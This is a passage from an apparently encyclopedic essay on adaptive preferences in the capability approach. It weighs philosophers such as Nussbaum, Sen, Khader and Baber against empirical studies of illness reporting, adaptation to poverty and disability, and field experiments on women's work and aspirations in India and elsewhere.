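This argument depends on a step that Nussbaum does not explicitly take. A defender could say that a literate person who thinks reading is worthless can still read, and that the same is true of most capabilities on Nussbaum's list. The defender could also say that the state is only refusing to let a preference limit what it provides, not declaring the preference false. But Nussbaum has called preferences that conflict with her list "corrupt and mistaken", which makes this defence harder for her to use.

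Terlazzo suggests that in the clear cases of adaptive preferences, people would be very unlikely to want the same things if they reflected on them in better circumstances. On this view, the fault lies with circumstances that didn't give people room to work out what they want. She would keep lists like Nussbaum's as guides to what tends to get in the way, such as hunger or lack of schooling. If a woman gained enough food and schooling, thought again and kept her preference, it would no longer be adaptive, whatever it was for. Terlazzo later developed this into a theory of autonomy that sets requirements for the options a person has, but not for the one she ends up preferring.

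Terlazzo still has to say which circumstances are better. She answers that they are the ones that help people form their own views. This is a more modest claim than a full theory of the good, but someone from a tradition that values obedience above independent judgment could reject even that. It is also unclear whose reflection should count, since better circumstances may change a person deeply. In a later paper, *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that because some experiences transform people, the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from the perspective of one time in her life and unobjectionable from the perspective of another.

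### Contented disabled people

Sen used the example of a disabled man who takes pleasure in small mercies to show that contentment can be misleading. Many disabled people would object to this use of their contentment. Some say that their disability is not a misfortune and that they wouldn't want a cure. Nussbaum's list includes being able to use the senses, so by her rule it could seem that a deaf woman's settled preference not to hear shouldn't count.

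The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this reasoning makes a low opinion of disability impossible to refute. If we assume that being deaf is bad, and so dismiss deaf people's contentment as adaptive, nothing they tell us about their lives can count against our assumption. She notes that one could dismiss what contented gay people say in the same way.

Khader does better here because she asks whether a preference would survive in better conditions. For the deaf woman, better conditions might mean interpreters, captions and employers who don't discriminate, and these wouldn't obviously make her want to hear. But someone who assumes that hearing is part of flourishing would take better conditions to include hearing, and would repeat the reasoning Barnes criticises. So it matters that Khader's practitioners consult disabled people about what flourishing is before deciding that they lack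 it.

Jessica Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, distinguishes two ways a preference can be unreliable. It can be a poor guide to what is good for the person, or a poor guide to what society owes her. Suppose a wheelchair user doesn't mind that the local theatre can only be reached by steps, because she has no interest in plays. She may be right about her own life, and the theatre should still have a ramp. The distinction lets a capability theorist believe what disabled people say about their lives without using their contentment as an excuse to do nothing. It doesn't settle what society owes people, so Barnes and Nussbaum could still disagree about that.

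### A woman who prefers that her brothers eat first

A young woman whose family always has plenty of food might say she prefers that her brothers eat before she does. Khader would have little reason to be suspicious, since eating last does not leave the woman undernourished, and an outsider who objected might be mistaking an unfamiliar custom for deprivation. Nussbaum's list of capabilities also includes being treated as having equal worth, so she would want to know whether the custom teaches the woman that she matters less. Superson would be the most critical, because if the woman wants to eat last because she thinks men are more important, the custom serves her brothers at the expense of her standing, however much food is left.

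Now suppose that food is short and she often goes hungry. Khader would ask what would happen if she ate first. Perhaps she is counting on her brothers to take her in if her marriage fails, and she gives up food to keep their goodwill. Narayan and Baber would see this as a bargain, and Khader would see it as a trade-off that her dependence on them has forced on her. The remedy would be to make her less dependent on her brothers.

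If instead she sincerely believes that sisters should go without, the verdicts differ. Nussbaum would not let her preference count against guaranteeing her enough food. Khader would suspect that the preference was inappropriately adaptive and talk it over with her, perhaps asking whether she wants the same for her daughters. Terlazzo would want to know whether she would still believe it if she had enough food, an education and the freedom to refuse. If so, Terlazzo would accept the preference as the woman's own, even if she sometimes went hungry because of it.

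Elster would ask whether she used to want to eat with her brothers. If she did, and the wish faded without her noticing because her family would never have allowed it, he would call her preference adaptive, even in the house with plenty of food. If she decided that resentment was making her miserable and trained herself to enjoy feeding her brothers, he would call it character planning, even if she was hungry. If she had never wanted anything else, the fox would be a poor comparison, and Elster could say only that she wasn't free to do otherwise.

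Suppose a charity offers a woman a meal of her own, and she gives it to her brothers. Nussbaum would let her give it away but would think she undervalued her own health. Superson would say that a woman who appreciated her equal worth would have no reason to want this. Khader would keep talking with her about the choice. Terlazzo would leave her alone if the preference had survived reflection in better circumstances, and Elster would do so if she had deliberately trained herself to want to give the meal away.

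## Do deprived people's preferences adapt, and do they change when options open?

All of these accounts assume that deprived people's wants sometimes shrink to fit their options. Hardly anyone has managed to ask the same people what they wanted both before and after their options narrowed. Most researchers have instead recorded things that are easier to measure but aren't preferences, such as how satisfied people feel or how ill they say they are.

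### Reported illness in India

The oldest figures come from Singur, a rural area near Calcutta, where a public health institute surveyed villagers in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Sen later compared the answers of widows and widowers. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Almost all of the gap came from "indifferent" health, which 45.6% of the widowers and none of the widows reported.

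The widows are unlikely to have been so much healthier, since they were among the worst-off people in rural Bengal. But the survey recorded only what people said. A widow may have thought her aches were not worth mentioning to a stranger, or she may have come to regard them as normal. Only the second possibility resembles adaptation, and even then her belief about what is normal had changed, but she might still have wanted the aches to stop.

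Sen (2002), in *Health*, made a similar argument about whole states. Kerala has the highest literacy and life expectancy in India, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where schools and medical services are very poor, has the lowest rate. For the same illnesses, Americans report even higher rates than people in Kerala. Sen's explanation is that people with more education and better medical care are better at recognising their illnesses, while people in Bihar may see treatable conditions as natural.

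Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, reviewed the national surveys from 1953 to 2014 and found that the ranking of the states was fairly stable. They advise caution about the ranking because the surveys changed their definition of illness over the years and allowed one member of a household to answer for another.

The pattern looks different when researchers compare individuals instead of states. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an earlier analysis by S. V. Subramanian and others, who used national surveys from 1995 to 2004. People with no schooling had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting some illness compared with people who had more schooling. For sickness in the previous fifteen days, their odds were 2.5 times those of people educated beyond secondary school. Srinivasan and colleagues' own analysis of the 2014 survey also found that people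 of lower social and economic status reported more illness. If deprivation generally made people overlook their illnesses, one would expect the opposite.

Both patterns could be real, because poor people may be so much sicker than rich people that they report more illness even though they overlook some of it. Kerala's high rate of reported illness may also arise because people who live longer have more years in which to be ill. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study of Kerala in which the odds of reporting an ailment were more than four times as high for people over 60 as for younger adults. In the same study, the highest-spending group was 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending group, which fits Sen's view better, but its author suspected that easier access to doctors accounted for some of the difference.

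*The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports of their health with their diagnostic test results. The reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. This supports Sen's warning about self-reports, but hypertension often has no symptoms, so many of the people who didn't report it were probably just unaware they had it.

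Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023), in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, came closer to measuring preferences. They described ten conditions of ill health to each of 2,311 adults in five Indian states. For each condition, the interviewer offered a choice between ten years of living with it and a shorter life in perfect health, and adjusted the shorter life until the person found the two equally good. Someone who thinks five healthy years are as good as ten years with the condition gives it a value of 0.5. If poor people had adapted to bad health, they should have been willing to give up fewer years to escape it, and so given the conditions higher values. The average value was 0.152 among the poorest fifth and 0.161 among the richest, and the difference was not statistically significant. Schooling and sex made no significant difference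 either. People with chronic ailments rated the same conditions about 0.05 lower than healthy people did, whereas adaptation would lead them to rate the conditions higher.

Jyani and colleagues' data don't fully support their conclusion that differences in reported illness simply reflect differences in health. Sen's worry is that people fail to notice their own conditions, but in this study the interviewers described the conditions to them. Another 301 people asked to be left out because they had not understood the exercise, and some of the least educated may have been among them. The answers also varied a lot by state. The average value was 0.061 in Tamil Nadu, where people report a lot of illness in the national surveys, and 0.273 in Haryana, where they report little. Perhaps rich and poor people in a state share an outlook on health, which would fit Sen's comparison of Kerala and Bihar,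 but five states are too few to show it.

### Getting used to poverty and disability

Sen's remark about taking pleasure in small mercies is a claim about feelings, and some of the best evidence on it comes from a rich country. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used German surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly between 1985 and 2012, covering almost 54,000 people in all. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, and fell further the poorer they were. It showed little sign of recovering as the spell went on, as it should have if people got used to poverty. The paper concludes that "poverty starts bad and stays bad". It also found no cause of becoming poor that explained the lack of adaptation.

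This result counts against the idea that people soon become content with whatever they have, but it is less informative about Jayamma. Most of the Germans had presumably known better times, and they had richer people around them, whereas Jayamma had never had equal pay. Clark and colleagues also measured satisfaction with life as a whole, and a person can remain dissatisfied with her life while giving up on particular things she used to want.

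*Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman 1978) compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 others. The paralysed people were happier than one might expect, but they rated their present happiness at 2.96 on a five-point scale, below the comparison group's 3.82. Many people believe that those who become disabled soon return to their old level of happiness, and they often cite this study. But the researchers interviewed each person only once, so they could not observe anyone adapting.

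Later researchers followed the same people over time and still disagreed. Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, tracked 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain from before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their happiness dropped by a moderate to large amount, and they adapted very little. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, used the same British survey with a different statistical model and estimated that people recovered between 30% and 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability was. Estimates of adaptation may therefore depend as much on the model as on the people studied. People may also change what they mean by a given rating. Someone who rates her life at seven out of ten after an accident may be comparing herself with other disabled people.

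*Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) compared the preferences of people living with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen for waste, with those of people whose colostomies had been reversed. Former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did, although both groups had experienced it. Current patients may have adapted to something they couldn't change. Or former patients may have forgotten how tolerable it was, in which case the people without the option of a normal bowel were the better judges.

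### Devaluing what one cannot have

Psychologists can control a person's options in a laboratory, which development researchers usually can't. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances, choose one of two to take home, and rate everything again. On average, the appliance a woman chose rose in her ratings and the one she rejected fell. This looked like evidence for Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which Elster relies on.

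Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that ratings of chosen items would rise relative to rejected ones even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman slightly prefers the toaster to the radio. Because ratings are imprecise, she may give both a five the first time. She then chooses the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, the toaster is likely to come out ahead because she preferred it all along. Chen and Risen confirmed this by having people rate items twice before they chose anything. The items they later chose had already risen relative to the ones they later rejected.

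Researchers have since redesigned the experiment to remove this error. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled about forty of the improved studies and still found a moderate effect. So choosing does seem to change preferences somewhat. But the women in Brehm's experiment could have had the radio by asking for it, which is very different from being barred from something.

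In an experiment closer to the fable of the fox and the grapes, *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963), 22 preschool children were forbidden to play with a toy they liked, sometimes with a mild threat and sometimes with a severe one. After the mild threat, eight children liked the toy less than before. After the severe threat, none liked it less and fourteen liked it more. The usual explanation is that a severe threat gives a child an obvious reason to leave the toy alone, so she doesn't need to tell herself it is dull. If adults react the same way, they may be least likely to stop wanting something when somebody is openly keeping it from them. The experiment was tiny and involved only young children, so it can only suggest this.

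In *Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?* (2020), Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent told randomly selected people that they had done badly on a first attempt at a test. These people expected a later top score to make them less happy than other participants expected, but when they got one, they were about as happy as everyone else. The participants had lost little that mattered, and the effect was on predicted feelings, but this is one of the few studies in which people first played down a goal and then reached it.

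The evidence for the theory behind the laboratory work has also weakened. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated another classic experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people. Participants wrote essays defending a view they disagreed with. The theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse would move further towards that view than the others, but they did not. The experiment did not test sour grapes, so it doesn't refute Elster, but it weakens the evidence for the mechanism he borrowed from Festinger.

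### Do wants change when options open?

Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) discusses two field studies of women who earned money. Zarina Bhatty interviewed women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad. Most had more money to spend and more say in how to spend it, and many thought women should have an income of their own. Maria Mies studied women in Narsapur who made lace at home for the world market. They regarded it as a spare-time activity that merely supplemented their husbands' work, and did not bargain for a fair wage. Perhaps earning changes a woman's outlook only if she and her family recognise what she does as work. But neither study followed a comparison group of women who were not offered the work, and women who already wanted independence may have been more likely to look for jobs.

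In *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?* (2012), Robert Jensen reports an experiment that dealt with this problem by choosing villages at random. For three years, recruiters visited 80 rural villages in northern India, told young women about jobs in call centres and other outsourcing firms, and helped them apply. Another 80 similar villages got no visits. The industry was so new that almost nobody in the villages knew about the jobs. Women in the visited villages who were aged 15 to 21 at the start were five or six percentage points less likely to marry or have a child during those years than women in the unvisited villages. They were also more likely to take jobs, stay in school or train for work. They said they wanted about 0.35 fewer children and wanted to work more steadily throughout their lives.

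Jensen measured both behaviour and stated wants, and the stated wants changed, but he may not have observed an adaptive preference being undone. When a woman says how many children she wants, she presumably has in mind the life she expects to lead. If a good job becomes available, she gives up more by having a child, so she may plan a smaller family even if she cares about work and children as much as before. An economist would say that her constraints had changed, not her preferences. To tell the two explanations apart, Jensen would have had to ask the women at the start what they would want if such jobs existed. The recruiters supplied knowledge as well as help, which complicates the interpretation further.

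Beaman, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, studied a law that reserved the leadership of randomly selected village councils in West Bengal for women. They surveyed adolescents and their parents in 495 villages. Parents generally had higher ambitions for sons than for daughters, and boys generally had higher ambitions for themselves than girls did. In villages where the leadership had been reserved for two elections, the gap was 25% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents than in villages where it had never been reserved. Girls there had also caught up with boys in schooling, and they spent less time on housework.

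Beaman and colleagues measured aspirations, which are closer to preferences than life satisfaction is. They found no sign that young women's job prospects had improved, so they think the girls were mainly responding to the example of a woman in charge. The law gave women a real new chance to lead a council, but few girls would ever do so, and they came to want mostly other things, such as more schooling. The change also took years, so an official who looked for it soon after the first election might have concluded that girls did not want more.

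The Ethiopian experiment changed how people saw their options without changing the options themselves. Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2014, *The Future in Mind*) showed poor villagers short documentaries about people from similar backgrounds who had done well in farming or small business. Other villagers saw ordinary television entertainment or nothing. Six months later, only those who had seen the documentaries had higher aspirations for things like income and their children's education. They also saved more and spent more on schooling. But the effect was larger among people who had higher aspirations to begin with, so if low aspirations are a sign of adaptation, the films had less effect on people who had adapted more.

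*On Her Own Account* (2021), by Field, Pande and colleagues, reports an experiment with women in rural India who were eligible for a public works programme that normally paid a woman's wages into the male household head's account. The researchers gave women their own accounts. For some of them, chosen at random, they also had the wages paid into those accounts and taught the women how to use them. These women went on to work more than women who had received only an account, and years later they were more accepting of women working. Their attitudes changed most in households where the norms against women working had been strongest, among people Nussbaum and Superson would worry about. Still, what a woman approves of for women in general may differ from what she wants for herself.

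### When few people take up an option

An option may also stay open without many people using it. According to Robeyns in LibreTexts, Tania Burchardt examined the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in one week of that year. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, those with a history of deprivation were much less likely to stay. The teenagers' stated aspirations also varied with their background. Adaptation would produce this pattern, but a teenager from a poor family may have needed to earn money or doubted that a qualification would lead to a job. The data don't show which of them would have stayed if those things had been different. Robeyns thinks adaptive preferences are real, but she quotes the development scholar David Clark, who found only "limited support" for the adaptation argument in the evidence from developing countries.

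Sometimes people decline an option because it isn't very good. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015), in *The Miracle of Microfinance?*, studied a lender that opened branches in 52 of 104 Hyderabad neighbourhoods, chosen at random. More than a year later, about 27% of eligible households there had a microloan, compared with 18% in the other neighbourhoods, where people could borrow from other lenders. There was no clear gain in women's power within the home. Many households without a microloan had no use for one that they would have to start repaying almost at once, so it would be odd to infer that they had adapted to life without credit.

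In other cases people want the option but not in the form on offer. Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024), in *Bringing Work Home*, offered women in West Bengal short-term paid digital work. About 15% accepted when they had to work in an office, compared with about 48% when they could work at home while looking after their children. Women who started with home-based work were later more willing to take a job outside the home. If the researchers had offered only the office job, they might have thought that most of these women preferred not to work.

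Whether a woman works may also depend on what her husband thinks the neighbours believe. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed young married men in Riyadh. Most privately approved of women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a random half of them the true figure, and 32% of that half then signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. A few months later, 16% of the wives in the first group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the second. The study provides almost no evidence of what the wives wanted. The number of women applying for jobs would have reflected their husbands' mistake as well as their own preferences.

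A trial can sometimes show whether people would like an option they have been passing up. In northern Bangladesh, many families went hungry before the harvest although someone could have gone to a city to find work. Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014), in *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology*, offered randomly selected households $8.50 towards the journey. The offer led 22% of households to send someone who would not otherwise have gone, and their families ate better. One and three years later, with no further payment, these households were still eight to ten percentage points more likely to send someone than households that had received no offer. The families had wanted more food all along. The researchers attribute their earlier reluctance to the risk of losing the fare when close to starving, and the continued migration to what migrants learned about finding work. When a charity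 expanded the scheme to many more villages in 2017, the offer no longer increased migration, and the charity later closed the programme.

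## Why do capability theorists take adaptation to count against preference satisfaction?

The evidence supports only the claim that deprivation leads some people to want less, while many others still want more but don't expect to get it. That may be enough for capability theorists. They object to preference satisfaction as a general theory of welfare, so a few clear cases in which it gives the wrong answer would count against it.

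1. Long deprivation lowers what some people want.
2. Preference satisfaction measures how well a person is doing by how far she gets what she wants.
3. So it rates some badly deprived people as doing well.
4. That rating is wrong.
5. So welfare needs a measure that does not rest on what people want.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen argued that the happiness and desire views of welfare both neglect two things. The first is a person's physical condition, since on these views hunger and illness affect her welfare only if they change how she feels or what she wants. In a passage that LibreTexts reproduces, Sen says that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still score highly if she has learned to have "realistic" desires. The second, which he called valuation neglect, is what people judge valuable on reflection. Sen therefore thought economists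 should consult deprived people's considered values instead of their desires.

By the time of *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen's examples included sharecroppers, sweatshop workers and housewives in very sexist cultures. Oki (2012), in *The capability approach and development policies*, quotes him as saying that such people may "lack the courage to demand any radical change" and may even adjust their desires to what seems feasible. Only the adjustment of desires counts against preference satisfaction. A sweatshop worker who is afraid to ask for shorter hours still wants them, so a preference theorist would agree that she is doing badly.

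Nussbaum asks a more political question, whether existing preferences should settle a country's constitutional principles. She criticises subjective welfarism, the view that all existing preferences count equally and that society should aggregate them. She says this view implies that we should leave Jayamma's wages alone because Jayamma accepts them, and that the women near Mahabubnagar didn't need clean water because they weren't agitating for it. Few economists hold so simple a view, though she thinks Milton Friedman did. She also rejects the opposite extreme, which she calls platonism, the view that people's desires are irrelevant to what is good.

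### Do deprived people prefer less?

Jayamma's acceptance of her wage doesn't show that she would rather have it than a higher one. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) uses this point to defend preference satisfaction. She thinks Nussbaum treats a desire as a felt longing, whereas a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given the relevant information and time to think. Someone who has never heard of Sanskrit may still prefer studying it to studying Spanish, if she would choose it once she knew about it.

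Baber thinks Jayamma would most like a better job and no anger, then her present job without anger, and last her present job with anger. Since Jayamma has good reason to think the better job is out of reach, she does best by not getting upset. Baber compares this to her own diet. She has stopped craving bread and cheese, but she would go back to them at once if they weren't fattening. A convincing low-calorie Stilton would make her better off, although she no longer yearns for the real one.

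If this is right, clean water would make the women near Mahabubnagar better off even if they had never longed for it, because deprivation lowered their desires and expectations but did not change their preferences. A preference theorist would then have as much reason as Nussbaum to want the water supplied.

Baber also denies that her theory rates anyone as doing well. It only determines which of two situations is better for a person, and because that person could always imagine something better or worse, the ranking has no top or bottom. This avoids the mistake that capability theorists complain of. But Sen wanted to be able to say that the widows of Singur were worse off than the widowers, and a separate ranking for each person can't establish that.

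The more one counts as relevant information, the fewer preferences can turn out to be adaptive. Baber discusses surveys in which many women said a husband could be justified in beating his wife. In Nigeria the share fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and in Benin from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Baber suspects that many women were only reporting the local rules. She thinks people learned through education and wealth that others live by different rules, and she treats not knowing this much like not knowing a fact. But a woman who learns that some societies condemn wife-beating, and then decides that they are right, has also changed her mind about what husbands may do. If Baber counts the new view as what the woman preferred all along, almost any change of values that follows an education will look like the discovery of an old preference.

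Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change. Her example is the Stockholm bank robbery of 1973, in which hostages became attached to their captors. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister from the vault and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. She later said that in such a situation your values and morals change. Baber contrasts Ehnmark with the women Nussbaum describes, who took better options once they believed they could have them.

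Baber thinks preference changes like Ehnmark's are rare among deprived women, and the Bangladeshi families who kept migrating after one subsidised journey fit her view well. But if capability theorists only need counterexamples, rare ones are enough. Baber's reply shows that the argument from adaptation covers fewer people than Nussbaum supposes and may not cover Jayamma. The reply doesn't apply to a deprived woman whose preferences have changed as thoroughly as Ehnmark's did.

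### Can preference theorists discard distorted preferences?

Economists who defend preference satisfaction usually allow some corrections. Christopher Bliss, whom Nussbaum discusses, thinks an expert may overrule people in a poor country who don't realise how unhealthy they are. Nussbaum compares this to giving someone eyeglasses, because the expert improves a person's view of her situation without changing her aims. Harsanyi's test for true preferences also requires careful reasoning and a fit state of mind. If that test discards the preferences that deprivation has distorted, preference satisfaction no longer rates contented but deprived people as doing well.

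Nussbaum replies that Harsanyi can't explain what a fit state of mind is without relying on values that don't come from people's preferences. She doubts that Vasanti was in a fit state of mind while terrified of her husband, or Jayamma while she took it for granted that men control the money. To rule out such cases, Harsanyi would have to require that people be free from fear and traditional hierarchy and have a sense of their own worth. Nussbaum thinks these requirements would take him far from a theory that derives what is good from what people want.

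Nussbaum illustrates the problem with videos made by members of SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in India. Poor women who watched other poor women working as health workers said they gained the confidence to do the same. But videos can also teach women to stay indoors all day, or to believe that they exist to be abused. We might say that only the first kind of video brings out women's true preferences. Nussbaum thinks we can make that distinction only because we already value self-respect and economic independence.

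The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to keep values out of his account. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person reflects repeatedly on the facts without anyone using prestige, reward or evaluative language to sway her. He expected this to remove an aversion to collecting garbage or to marrying someone of another race, because people pick up such aversions from their culture rather than from experience. Nussbaum points out that people also learn from their culture to hate cruelty and love free speech, so the therapy might remove those attitudes too. Brandt also describes a rich man who grew up poor in the Depression and still eats stale bread and wears second-hand clothes. Brandt says the man's desire to save is exaggerated, but Nussbaum asks how Brandt could know this without some view of how much a person ought to care about money.

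Her reply works well against Brandt, who claimed that his method was free of values. It is less effective against a preference theorist who admits to relying on some values. The rule that nobody may threaten a woman while she makes up her mind is a moral requirement, but it leaves open what she will decide, whereas Nussbaum's list settles in advance that she should have certain capabilities. A preference theorist could accept the rule and still let the woman's own conclusions determine what is good for her.

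Nussbaum doubts that everyone has better preferences that would emerge under the right conditions. Her example is Rabindranath Tagore's story "Haimanti". The narrator loves and respects his educated wife, whose health is failing because his family mistreats her. A doctor says she must get away, but the narrator's father refuses to let her go. The narrator does nothing, although he could have left with her, and she dies. He first describes his love as his true feeling and his obedience as mere habit, but then admits that his habits are also part of who he is. Nussbaum concludes that some people have no autonomous self beneath their habits for a procedure to uncover.

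The story is better evidence about whether husbands will support reform than about their wives' welfare. Nussbaum herself says that Haimanti's preferences clearly support the list of capabilities. Nussbaum expects that women who are well informed and unafraid will mostly want what is on the list, so she and a careful preference theorist will usually recommend the same policies. When an informed woman still prefers to go without something on it, Nussbaum keeps to the list and the preference theorist defers to the woman.

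### Does it matter that the preference is adaptive?

The remaining disagreement is about whether a badly deprived person can be doing well if she really does prefer her life as it is. Sen and Nussbaum think she can't. Nussbaum quotes Sen's remark that a person's inability to get enough food "is itself important", whether or not she minds. Someone who accepts preference satisfaction will reject this, since on that view nothing is good or bad for a person apart from what she prefers. The argument from adaptation is supposed to give him a reason to change his mind, but it seems to do so only if he already agrees that the deprived person is badly off.

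The philosopher Dale Dorsey makes a related argument that if something is wrong in the usual examples, it can't be that the preferences are adaptive. Suppose two women are content never to have learned to read. One grew up in a village without a school, and the other grew up next to a good school and hated lessons. If being illiterate makes the first woman's life worse, it presumably does the same to the second, who adapted to nothing. If it harms only the first woman, something else must distinguish them, such as the injustice of having had no school. Either way, something other than adaptation seems to explain the harm.

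One reply is that adaptation can itself involve a mistake. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) argues that some adaptive preferences are irrational because people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. For example, a man might want a promotion because he wants "a good job". After missing it, he might start using that phrase to mean a job with short hours, and believe he is still applying his old standard. This may be a good account of the fox, but it doesn't help much with people who have never known anything else, because they had no earlier standard to abandon. An error in reasoning also doesn't show that someone is badly off, since the man with short hours might be right to be pleased with his job.

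Nussbaum can accept much of Dorsey's argument. When she compared the short man with the serf, she already explained the difference by what each had given up. She describes the claim that deprivation matters in itself as the flip side of the argument from adaptation. On this reading, adaptation explains how a person's wants can diverge from her welfare, but saying that they have diverged requires a separate judgement about what people need.

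Adaptation still makes the error worse in practice because it doesn't affect everyone equally. If the errors in people's wants were random, they might roughly cancel out across a population. Sen worries that the people with the least will tend to ask for the least. Nussbaum adds that privileged people get used to having others look after them and may be unusually discontented when nobody does. A government that used dissatisfaction to decide where to spend money would give too little to the poor and too much to the rich. A preference theorist might accept this as a reason to distrust surveys of what people want and still hold that people's true preferences are what matter.

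### From rejecting desire to measuring capabilities

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that capabilities are the right measure. Happiness looks like a poor replacement for preference satisfaction, since people's feelings may adapt as well as their wants, but there are other candidates. John Rawls proposed measuring people's shares of primary goods, such as rights, income and the social bases of self-respect, which are useful whatever a person's aims are. An official can count these without asking anyone what she wants. As Oki explains, Sen objects that a disabled person may have more primary goods than an able-bodied person and still have less chance of leading a normal life, but this objection has nothing to do with adaptation.

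Achieved functionings are a closer alternative to capabilities, and measuring them also avoids the problem of adaptation. A doctor could have weighed the women near Mahabubnagar and found that they were malnourished, whatever they thought about their condition. A list of things that are good for people, such as health and knowledge, would work just as well. Anyone who prefers capabilities needs a reason to care about what people could have as well as what they do have.

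Capability theorists measure options rather than functionings out of respect for choice. A person who is fasting and one who is starving can score the same on a measure of functionings. Nussbaum thinks that governments that pushed everyone into the same way of living would not be respecting them, even if that way of living was healthy. In his Dewey Lectures, published in 1985, Sen distinguished a person's well-being from her agency, which includes goals other than her own well-being. A campaigner on hunger strike, for example, might be lowering her well-being to achieve something she cares about more. A measure based only on her physical condition would miss this.

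This reason for choosing capabilities is in tension with the argument against preferences. Capability theorists distrust a deprived woman's desires when judging how well she is doing, but they trust her to decide what to do with her opportunities. Nussbaum defends the combination by comparing it to religious freedom. A state can refuse to impose any religion, even one it believes to be true, while still requiring everyone to respect other people's freedom of conscience. Similarly, she would not let mistaken desires determine which opportunities people are guaranteed, but she would let people act on those desires once they have the opportunities. She also admits that her idea of choice is not neutral, since it emphasises "the critical activity of reason", which many people's actual thinking does not reflect.

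The defence is consistent, but it doesn't exclude the effects of adaptation. In LibreTexts, Robeyns points out that someone may have a capability and wrongly believe that it isn't open to her, or that she ought not to use it. This may have been true of some of Burchardt's sixteen-year-olds. If capability is the measure, they all had the same opportunity to stay in education, and those who left seem to have chosen freely. Measuring functionings would at least show that poor teenagers were getting less schooling. Measuring capabilities instead protects the nun's choice, but it also makes these teenagers easier to overlook.

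Adaptation may also affect which capabilities people think are important. Sen doesn't provide a fixed list and leaves much of the choice to public discussion. But according to LibreTexts, a group whose members have learned to have low aspirations may leave things off the list because they think they will never get them. Robeyns notes that some versions of the capability approach amount to a desire-fulfilment view of well-being, and those versions have the same problem.

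Oki defends Sen by arguing that Sen sees people with adaptive preferences as having failed to examine their values from positions other than their own. The remedy is to help them see alternatives and then let them decide. Oki calls this an enlightening policy and thinks it is less paternalistic than Nussbaum's approach, which he groups with that of the economists David Clark and Mozaffar Qizilbash. He concedes that it may leave people subject to the majority's whims. For example, if most people in a village have adapted to keeping girls at home, a vote on which capabilities matter could confirm that practice.

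Nussbaum's list is less exposed to this, though she did consult people when writing it. She once thought of property only as a means to other things, but gave it a more prominent place after women in India told her how much holding land in their own names mattered to them. She added the ability to live in relation to animals and nature because Scandinavian colleagues insisted on it, while some South Asian participants thought it a romantic luxury. If desires can adapt, why should she trust any of these opinions? Nussbaum answers that some desires, such as those for food, health and security, are fairly permanent features of human beings, which a culture can blunt but not remove.

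Nussbaum also thinks that people who gain a central capability don't want to lose it. Women who have learned to read do not ask to become illiterate again. Some women go back to wearing the veil, but they are choosing how to live themselves and rarely want the law to require it of everyone. Nussbaum's example is Hamida Khala, a Pakistani woman who regretted having given up veiling but fiercely opposed a campaign to make it compulsory. Elster used the same test, whether people want to go back, to separate learning from adaptation. Nussbaum thinks the test gives a less clear result for contact with nature, since people seem able to get used to having it or not having it.

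The test is useful but not conclusive. People tend to value a thing more once they own it, so they might refuse to give up a new opportunity partly because it is now theirs. Nussbaum herself cites this tendency, called the endowment effect, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein as evidence that existing arrangements shape preferences. The effect seems unlikely to be the whole reason women value being able to read, but it is harder to rule out for less obvious items on the list.

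Even a good list of capabilities leaves open how much each item matters. Baber observes that Nussbaum's list includes living a life of normal length and being able to play, but that it gives no guidance on whether a rich country should spend its money on keeping the very old alive or on longer lives and more recreation for people in poor countries. Ranchers and hikers may want the same land, and each can appeal to something on the list. To settle such conflicts, someone has to decide how much each capability matters compared with the others. If people's preferences decide this, those who have adapted to going without schooling may give schooling little weight.

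## Can a person's options be measured without consulting preferences?

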